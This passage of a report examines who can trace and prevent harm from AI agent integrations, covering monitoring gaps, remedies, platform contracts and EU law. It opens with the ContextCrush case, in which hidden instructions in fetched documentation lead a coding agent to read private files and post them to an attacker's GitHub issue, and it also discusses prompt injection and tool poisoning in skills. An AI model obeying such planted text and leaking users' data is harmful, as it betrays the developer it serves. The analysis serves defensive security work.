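ContextCrush, an attack described in Noma Security's whitepaper, shows how a leak can pass through several companies without an obvious error. As Help Net Security describes it, a developer using Cursor asks for help with some code, and the agent fetches a library's documentation from Context7. Someone has hidden instructions in that text. The agent follows them, reads files on the developer's computer, and copies the contents into a GitHub issue (a discussion entry) that the attacker controls. The attacker gets source code or credentials without the developer seeing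 anything but ordinary coding help.

The table below shows what each party would probably have on record, based on how these services normally work, not on logs from the attack.

| Party | Likely record | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Context7 | An agent requested documentation and received it | This is what the service is for |
| Cursor, as host application | The agent fetched a page, read some files and created an issue | Coding agents do all three in legitimate work |
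| GitHub | A signed-in account posted text in an issue | The account had permission to post |
| Model provider | The model received text and wrote valid tool calls | None of the calls caused an error |
| Developer | The agent helped with the code | The developer got the help they asked for |

To notice the attack, someone would have to connect the documentation page with the file reads and the new issue, and ask why a coding question required posting private files. Context7 has only the documentation page, and GitHub has only the new issue. Cursor and the model provider handle every step, because everything passes through the model's context, but they may not keep it in a searchable form. A full-text log would include the hidden instructions, which a log of tool names and outcomes would omit, but it would also contain the stolen source code, so it would need protection.

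Context7 is best placed to remove the poisoned text, but it can't tell from its own records that the text did any harm. Another user's agent might fetch the same page the next day and produce another normal entry.

### Why skills are harder to trace

The main difference in Noma's comparison is that a host can record every call to a tool, but for a skill it can record only the loading of the instructions. Once loaded, the instructions are part of the text the model works from, along with the user's messages, the tool descriptions and anything the model has fetched, so no separate event occurs when the model follows a particular instruction.

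Suppose the notes company's skill for weekly summaries tells the agent to "leave the user's notebook tidy". The user loads the skill, chats for ten minutes and says that her notes are a mess. The agent then deletes four old notes with a file tool. The log shows when the skill loaded and when the notes disappeared, but the cause could be the skill, the user's remark, both or a mistake by the model. Noma argues in the whitepaper that a skill's effect depends on the state of the conversation, so nobody can list its possible effects in advance as they could with source code.

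An investigator could replay the conversation many times with and without the skill. If the agent deleted notes in 40 of 100 runs with the skill and in 2 of 100 without it, the skill would clearly be part of the cause. But this test requires the conversation, which the skill's author doesn't have, and the same model, which the provider may have replaced by then.

OX's figures support the idea that the danger in skills lies mostly in their text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26 percent of the skills OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while none ran code during installation or loading. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent ran code at those stages. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44 percent of skills, apparently counting only those it had flagged. A security team that watches only for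 suspicious programs would miss such instructions.

However, Noma distinguishes tools from skills a little too sharply. A call's log records what the tool received and returned, but the model's choice to make the call is as hard to explain as its response to a skill. Tool descriptions also influence the model without producing an event of their own, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed. And if a skill contains a script, the host can record when the script runs. Skills are harder to trace mainly because they work more by influencing the model than through recorded calls.

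### How downstream developers cope

Developers could make up for some missing information by asking more questions and testing more. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines how much they do this. The researchers interviewed 18 people, surveyed 86, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

The study covers developers who build products on pre-trained models, which other organisations have trained and released for reuse, but it does not cover tool integrations. Its participants are closest to application developers, and they probably see more than the notes company does. They choose their model, and one interviewee gets a notification of every prompt and its output. The notes company doesn't choose the model that calls its tools, and a user can connect its integration to several host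 applications with different models.

Even so, few interviewees described looking closely at what they were building on. Five of the 18 mentioned studying information about the model before using it, and eight mentioned trusting the companies behind their models or tools to follow good safety practice. In the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the biggest challenges, each averaging 4.26 out of 5. About 85 percent of respondents agreed that they lacked adequate systems for monitoring their products after release. One interviewee wanted a dashboard that would reveal safety problems before users complained.

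Complaints are especially valuable to an integration developer because a user who explains what happened also supplies the conversation the developer didn't see. Yet collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8 percent of respondents never did it.

The ranking of these challenges isn't reliable. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of difficulties that the interviewees had mentioned, and ten of the 11 scored between 4.00 and 4.26. The survey is fair evidence that developers feel they have too little documentation and monitoring, but not that these shortages are their worst problems. Nearly half of the respondents had only one or two years of experience with deep learning, and the survey relied on their own accounts of what they do.

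The incident data are also incomplete. Unreliable models featured in 50.3 percent of the cases, and leaks of private data from a model in only about 2 percent. Gao and colleagues think data problems appear rarely because the database records what users can see. People can see a self-driving car run a red light, but nobody would have seen the notes company's leak to the analytics firm, so the low figure is not evidence that such leaks are rare.

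### Which remedies would help?

Each of the following measures would fill some of the gaps in the first table.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | What would stay hidden | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call traces | The steps that led to a call, to whoever holds the trace | The cause of the model's choice; a remote server's code | Users' privacy |
| Component lists | The outside packages in a server, to application developers and auditors | Whether a remote server really runs those packages | Help to attackers |
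| Notice of model changes | When a model changed, to all downstream developers | How the change affects a particular tool | Model providers' trade secrets |
| Shared test environments | The full context of test conversations, to integration developers and auditors | Real users' conversations; a remote server's code | Trade secrets; help to attackers |
| Incident reports to developers | The events around a harmful call, to the developers involved | Harm that nobody noticed | Privacy; a warning to dishonest developers |

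A **call trace** links the user's request to every call and reply that followed. It would have been the most useful record in the ContextCrush case because it would have shown the documentation page, the file reads and the GitHub issue in one sequence. Many companies can't produce one. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain, and only one in eight said they could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. In the public sector, the share was 8.8 percent. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and the respondents judged their own organisations, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

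Traces are also more useful for explaining harm after it happens than for preventing it. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 37 percent of agents in an assessment by the AIRQ project scored well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm.

An application developer can keep traces for its own product, but sending them to every integration developer would expose private conversations to companies that had no need to read them. The host could instead send the notes company a label with each call to `share_note`, showing whether the email address came from the user's message or only from text that a tool had returned. In the earlier example, the label would distinguish the sister's address from the stranger's without revealing anything else the users had said. This would work well for addresses and account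 numbers, which the host can match exactly, but badly for anything the model had reworded. An attacker might also persuade a user to type the address herself.

A list of packages with their hashes would have shown Corelight's team that its pinned server kept changing. But Glow Labs found that an MCP server an agent installs on its own may not appear in any dependency file or software inventory, according to Help Net Security. To monitoring software, the installation looks routine because a trusted process is installing a public package. The host application starts the server, so it would have to produce the list.

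A component list for a remote server is only the publisher's claim. It could still help if a package turned out to have a serious flaw, because application developers could ask the publishers who list that package whether they had updated it. If the list were public, attackers could also use it to find servers that might have the flaw. Giving the list only to customers and auditors would reduce this risk, but an attacker could still become a customer. The trade-secret objection is weaker here, because the names of outside packages reveal little about a company's own code.

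**Notice of model changes.** Suppose the host moves to a new model that writes full sentences in the search field of `search_notes`, where the old one wrote two or three words. Searches begin to fail, and the notes company looks for a fault in its server. If the host had sent a dated notice, the company would know to rerun its tests, including those with hostile notes, on the new model. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations releasing models update their documentation with each version. In their survey, 83 percent of respondents agreed that monitoring and maintaining models over time was a challenge.

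Notifying developers of model changes is probably the easiest of the five measures, because the provider already knows when it changes a model. Providers may object that early notice would reveal unreleased products, or that they often try several versions at once on different users. They could address the first objection by giving notice on the day of the change. To address the second, the host could attach a model version to each call, so the notes company could compare failures between versions. Even then, the company would have to find out for itself how a change affected its tools.

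In a **shared test environment**, the notes company could run its integration in the real host application, with a current model, invented users and some other common tools. Because the conversations would contain no private data, the host could show the company everything, including the calls its tools didn't get. An auditor could use the same set-up to repeat the company's tests. This measure would show the integration developer more of what it currently can't see than any other in the table, but only for situations that someone thought to test.

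The obstacle is the model's instructions. Neumann and Singh warn that revealing safety-related instructions could help attackers write text that defeats them, and they suggest selective disclosure as a compromise. A model provider could run its hidden instructions in the test environment without displaying them, so the notes company would see how the model behaved but not always why. Attackers could use the environment to refine their own tools, although they can already do much of this with an ordinary account. Verifying identities and limiting the number of runs would make the environment less useful to attackers but would somewhat inconvenience everyone else.

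**Incident reports to developers.** If Cursor discovered the ContextCrush leak, it could tell Context7 which page had caused it, and Context7 could remove the page for everybody. The report would need the page's address, the time and a description of what the agent did, but not the developer's source code. Lagermann's experience at Corelight suggests that such reports can lead to repairs. He notified the maintainers or distributors of the 23 servers with loose dependencies. He told Help Net Security that one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents then changed its security review to check for the problem, and that another vendor began repackaging its server. He mentions no other results, so the rest may have done nothing.

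A report can also reach the wrong person. If the developer is the attacker, early notice gives them time to delete evidence or move to a new name. Whoever finds the problem should tell the platform first when the harm looks deliberate and the developer first when it looks like a mistake, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Reports also need someone to receive them. In Gravitee's survey, 97 percent of respondents had agents that call other agents, but only 27 percent had defined who was accountable across the chain.

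### What would stay hidden

Even with all five measures in place, an application developer still could not confirm what code most remote servers run. Traces stop at the server's reply, and a shared test environment can use a different copy of the server from the one customers get. Only direct access to the running system or remote attestation, in which the hardware provides evidence of which program it has loaded, would address this. The publisher would have to agree to either.

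No one would fully know why a model made a particular tool call, because replays can show only that a piece of text made such a call more likely.

Integration developers would also still know little about real conversations, and it would be wrong to give them full access. A user who asks an assistant to find a medical note hasn't agreed to let the notes company read everything she said about her illness. Sharing those conversations would help developers find faults, but it would also give dishonest ones the data that a malicious integration tries to steal.

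For the parts that nobody can see, limiting what an agent may do is more dependable than keeping more records. Noma recommends narrow tools, a person's approval before irreversible actions, and credentials that belong to one user and expire, according to Help Net Security. The notes company's list of approved recipients is one such limit. It blocks the stranger's address without the company needing to know whether the model was following a hostile note, a badly worded skill or its own misreading of the request.

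## Who is responsible for the review?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to review an integration, but neither accepts a duty to do so in its terms for developers. Those terms make the developer responsible for the integration, and under OpenAI's terms for users, people use it at their own risk. If someone had discovered the notes company's leak to the analytics firm after both directories listed the integration, these contracts would settle much of the argument about who pays, but they would be less help in deciding who should have found the leak.

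### What each party agrees to

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), dated December 17, are a contract between OpenAI and anyone who builds an app for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, apply to users. Anthropic's directory terms are shorter, have no numbered clauses, and bind only developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Integration developer | Is solely responsible for the app (developer terms, 7.2); must keep it reasonably secure and promptly report flaws and breaches (2.1); covers OpenAI's losses from outside claims about it (6.1) | Warrants that the software is lawful and follows the directory policy; must accept and investigate reports of security flaws; covers claims arising from the software or from users' interactions with it |
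| Platform | May review or test an app but has no duty to monitor it (1.5); must keep its own services reasonably secure (2.2) | May review or test the software but has no duty to monitor it |
| User | Is solely responsible for actions taken through apps (service terms, 7(a)); must oversee agents and answer for what they do (14) | Not a party to these terms |

Under these developer terms, a listing carries no warranty from either company. OpenAI provides its app feature "as is" and limits its total liability to a developer to $100. Its exclusions apply only as far as the law allows, so a court could still hold the company responsible for more than its terms accept. Developers do give warranties to the platform, and OpenAI lets them decide what to promise their own users. Both companies also forbid developers to suggest that OpenAI or Anthropic endorses their software.

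OpenAI tells users that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI". This seems to conflict with its submission process, in which it verifies the publisher's identity and scans the tools. Both can be true if OpenAI has verified the publisher's name but not the software, though a user who sees a verified name in the directory could easily miss the difference. Similarly, Anthropic says in its directory policy that it reviews submissions to ensure they meet its safety and security standards, but its terms leave it free not to monitor them.

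OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. A careful user of the notes integration could do all of this and still not learn about the leak, because the privacy policy mentioned only usage statistics. The clause may protect OpenAI in a dispute, but it's a poor substitute for a review, because users did badly at spotting malicious servers in Song and colleagues' experiment.

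After the leak, the contracts would work roughly as follows. The user had authorised OpenAI to send her data to the notes company, and OpenAI does not accept responsibility for the data after that. If she brought a claim against OpenAI anyway, the notes company would have to cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees. Her own claim against the notes company would depend on its terms and on the law where she lives. OpenAI could remove the app at any time. The notes company had to report the breach promptly, but only after discovering it, and it didn't know the copies existed.

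A developer's promise to cover losses is worth only as much as the developer can pay. An established software company might be able to pay, but the student with a library search tool could not. The promise also works poorly when a combination of tools causes the harm. If notes leak through another publisher's mail tool, a claim would arguably relate to both apps, so OpenAI could ask both developers to cover it, although neither could have prevented the leak alone.

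Under the directory terms, the notes company has obligations to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to the firm that builds the assistant for estate agents. If that firm connects the notes server to its own product, it needs its own agreement with the notes company on notice of changes, access for auditors and payment for harm. OpenAI covers business customers like this firm against some intellectual property claims over the model's output, but not when the infringing material came from a third party's offering.

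A reasonable argument for terms like these is that if OpenAI had to pay for every fault in every plugin, it would probably list far fewer of them, and small developers would be dropped first. But a platform that bears little of the cost of a missed fault also has less reason to pay for reviewers. It still has some reason to, because missed faults can damage its reputation, particularly when the press names the directory along with the developer.

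### The dispute over MCP's official code

In April 2026 OX Security published a finding that raised the same question of who should prevent a fault. It concerned the official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build on MCP. A host starts a local server by running a command on the computer, then exchanges messages with the server through a channel called STDIO. The SDKs run whatever command the host gives them. This is normal when the computer's owner chose the command, but OX found products in which somebody else could choose it.

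The first was GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. It let users add an MCP server by supplying the command to start it. OX found that any command entered would run on the machine hosting the tool, even if no MCP server started and the user saw only an error. An attacker could therefore take over that machine. OX traced the behaviour to the official MCP code, through an adapter made by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. OX reported the problem to LangChain and Anthropic, and both replied that the behaviour was expected.

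In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security describes an architectural flaw that it says every developer who builds on the SDKs inherits. The company reports that it ran commands on six live production platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. It says the affected code has been downloaded over 150 million times and estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, though it counted only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. OX also sells a product that detects the flaw. The six takeovers are better evidence than the totals because they show that real products were vulnerable.

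Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX says Anthropic also considers the way the SDKs start servers a secure default, and expects developers to check any input that reaches it. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that MCP's designers avoid restricting what developers can run because MCP is supposed to be a universal standard. LangChain also holds application authors responsible for checking input, and makers of code editors argue that users must decide which workspaces to trust.

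The permission argument works for only some of the affected products. Anthropic mentions a file change, which suggests it had in mind a code editor, where an agent proposes to edit a settings file and the computer's owner can refuse. In GPT Researcher, the person who supplied the command did not necessarily own the machine that ran it, so their consent was no safeguard for the owner. The argument also fails for one code editor, Windsurf, which OX Security reports it could attack without any action by the user. Its attacks on the other four editors and coding agents it named did require some user action.

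OX's strongest point is that the SDK maintainers could change the code once, while thousands of developers would each have to discover the problem. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers told ITPro. OX's own list of affected products supports this point. Of its ten entries (possibly nine separate records, since one vulnerability number appears twice), three had a patch when OX published, one had a warning, and six were marked only as reported. The MCP project also has a procedure for such fixes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, when someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it and coordinate the fixes.

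flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four changes that OX proposed:

- The SDKs would run only commands declared in a manifest.
- They would block high-risk programs by default, using a list of permitted commands.
- A developer who wanted to build a command from changing input would have to switch on a setting marked as dangerous.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer with a verified identity.

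Such changes would protect each downstream project only once it adopted the new SDK version, so OX exaggerates when it says they would protect every project instantly. The pinned and abandoned servers that Corelight and Glow Labs found show how long old code can stay in use. A list of permitted commands also offers limited protection, since one of the flaws OX reported, in a product called Upsonic, let attackers get around such a list. Jake Moore of the security company ESET suggested to ITPro that Anthropic's refusal may mean the behaviour is hard to change without breaking things that work.

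The SDK maintainers also don't know where the command comes from, and only the application developer does. The same line of code is safe in a desktop program whose owner types the command but dangerous on a public website where a visitor types it, and an SDK can't distinguish the two cases using only the command. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, MCP's maintainers acknowledge in the specification that the protocol can't enforce consent or tool safety by itself, and they leave enforcement to hosts, clients and servers. The NSA likewise attributes much of the risk to how companies implement MCP.

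So Anthropic was right that this part of the SDK is meant to run commands, but wrong to treat the user's permission as a general answer. The third proposal on OX's list divides the work best. Developers who never build commands from outside input would notice no difference, and those who do would have to make a deliberate choice that an auditor could find by searching the code. The application developer would still have to decide who may set the command.

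According to ITPro, Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to state that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project similarly warns in its policy that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox", and makes anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them. This guidance is clear, but the default in the code matters more for people who don't read it.

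The dispute also shows a limit of directory reviews. The fault was in GPT Researcher, the product that started the MCP servers, not in any particular server. The notes company's integration could pass every check at OpenAI and Anthropic and then run inside a product that let strangers start programs on its machine. Only someone who reviewed that product would find the problem, and its application developer may never submit it to a directory.

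### Weaker safeguards on other companies' products

In early 2024, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, looked at how model providers supervised developers who built on their models. Its paper, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, describes a "chasm" between the protections on the providers' own products and those on third-party products. The providers' chatbots had content filters that users couldn't turn off, while companies that used the same models through an application programming interface (API) mostly received recommendations. Microsoft was a partial exception because its Azure service included a required filter.

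The report also found almost no way for a user of a third-party product to report abuse to the model provider. It argued that telling the application developer wasn't enough, because the developer might be the one breaking the rules. Enforcement looked weak even in OpenAI's own store for custom GPTs, where hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared within two days of the store's launch, although OpenAI's policy prohibited them.

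The Center for American Progress based its findings mainly on public policies and documentation, so they show what the providers required on paper, not how much harm followed. Six months later, it reviewed six developers again (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) and found that none had made the changes it recommended, according to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

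Some of this has changed for integrations. OpenAI now verifies publishers and scans their tools. Anthropic requires developers to provide verified contact details and a support channel for security concerns, and its directory terms oblige them to investigate flaws that third parties report. A report that goes only to the integration developer still has the weakness the think tank identified. If the notes company were secretly selling users' notes, it would be the wrong place to send a complaint.

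These newer checks cover outside software added to a provider's own product, but the 2024 finding was mostly about models that other companies use through an API. OpenAI now requires API customers to follow its documentation. It also withdraws its cover for intellectual property claims if a customer has disabled or ignored relevant safety features. That gives the maker of the estate agents' assistant a financial reason to keep those features on, but intellectual property claims have little to do with leaked notes. Only a new comparison of the same six companies would show whether the gap has narrowed.

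The think tank's report also gives two reasons why platforms hesitate to supervise outside developers. Monitoring can intrude on privacy, and strict approval can restrict competition. Facebook's light supervision contributed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside company misused users' data. Apple approves every app before it enters the App Store and has drawn complaints about its market power. A directory that reviewed every integration thoroughly would probably face similar complaints, especially from developers whose products compete with the model provider's own.

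### Three ways to assign the duty

Contracts can leave a gap when every party with bargaining power passes the duty to someone else. Governments could fill it, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways of doing so. The paper covers companies that modify somebody else's model, by training it further or adding software around it, and calls the company that made the model "upstream". It excludes companies that use a model as it is, so it doesn't cover the notes company but might cover an application developer.

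| Option | Main argument for | Main argument against | What it might mean for integrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | A regulator can act directly against whoever raised the risk | Costs fall hardest on small firms, and enforcement is difficult | The notes company must test its server and document where data goes |
| Duties on upstream developers | There are fewer of them, and they have more resources | A regulator can't reach a harmful downstream developer, and upstream firms may restrict or monitor too much | The host must check listings, control risky combinations and warn developers of model changes |
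| Guidance and liability | Neither needs a new set of rules, and liability applies only after harm | Many firms may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove fault | The notes company follows an audit guide, and a court decides whether it took reasonable care |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and including downstream risks in any regulation of upstream developers. They would add duties for downstream developers only if harm continued, and only for those who had knowingly weakened a regulated model's safeguards or had other reason to think they had raised the risk too much. Those developers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

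This caution is partly due to the number of organisations involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues also found that verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce", though they add that such a link is hard to prove.

The argument about numbers applies well to integrations, since a regulator could not inspect the tens of thousands of servers on open lists. The fear that strict duties would drive out small developers also applies.

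Two other parts of the argument apply less well to integrations. Williams and colleagues doubt that downstream developers can always identify the risks they create, since those developers may have little access to the model. Integration developers have the same difficulty with the model's behaviour, but they have full access to their own servers, so the notes company could have found the analytics leak without knowing anything about the model. Harm from integrations is also easier to document. With postmark-mcp, investigators could point to the exact version and line of code that copied people's emails.

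Both differences strengthen the case for giving integration developers some direct duties, limited to what they control. It would be reasonable to expect the notes company to know where its server sends data and to give notice when that changes, but not to take responsibility for every combination of tools that users might assemble. That responsibility fits the host application better, and an application developer that chooses the tools in advance should share it.

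Williams and colleagues point out that liability can fail because an injured person may be unable to prove that a developer was careless when the developer holds most of the information. With an integration, the evidence may be split among several companies. Williams and colleagues mention one remedy, a legal presumption that the developer is responsible, which the developer would have to rebut. For integrations, this would reward companies that keep good audit records.

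The NSA identifies gaps that organisations must address before using MCP in security-critical settings, but a notes company that ignores this guidance breaks no rule by doing so. The guidance could still matter in court, because official guidance may influence what a judge considers reasonable care.

### European law

Two European Union laws come closest to assigning these duties. Williams and colleagues note that one of them, the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give information and documentation to certain companies that build on those models. This helps the maker of the estate agents' assistant more than it helps the notes company, which doesn't build the model into anything.

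Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Systems that screen job applicants are high-risk, so if a recruitment firm built the notes integration into its screening product, the notes company would have to make such an agreement with the firm. Suppliers who release their tools publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The EU amended the Act in the 2026 Omnibus, so a supplier should check the amended text for its current duties and deadlines.

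The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to product safety law. It sets security requirements for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which can include AI systems, according to Williams and colleagues. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents from September 11, 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its product requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then assess a product before putting it on the market, though they may assess most products themselves.

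If the notes company supplied a local MCP server commercially, that server would probably count as such a product. The company's remote server is harder to classify, because the law covers remote processing mainly where a product depends on it to work. The law largely excludes non-commercial open-source software, which would include many of the servers on open lists.

Neither law, as adopted, specifically requires an outside review of AI integrations before publication. The nearest equivalent is the manufacturer's own assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, which would resemble the notes company's self-review more than a directory's check. Other countries' laws, or rules for industries such as health care, could require more. Where none do, the platform's own rules govern a directory's review, and the platform can change them. Anthropic may change its directory terms without notice, and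 material changes to OpenAI's developer terms can generally take effect 15 days after OpenAI announces them.
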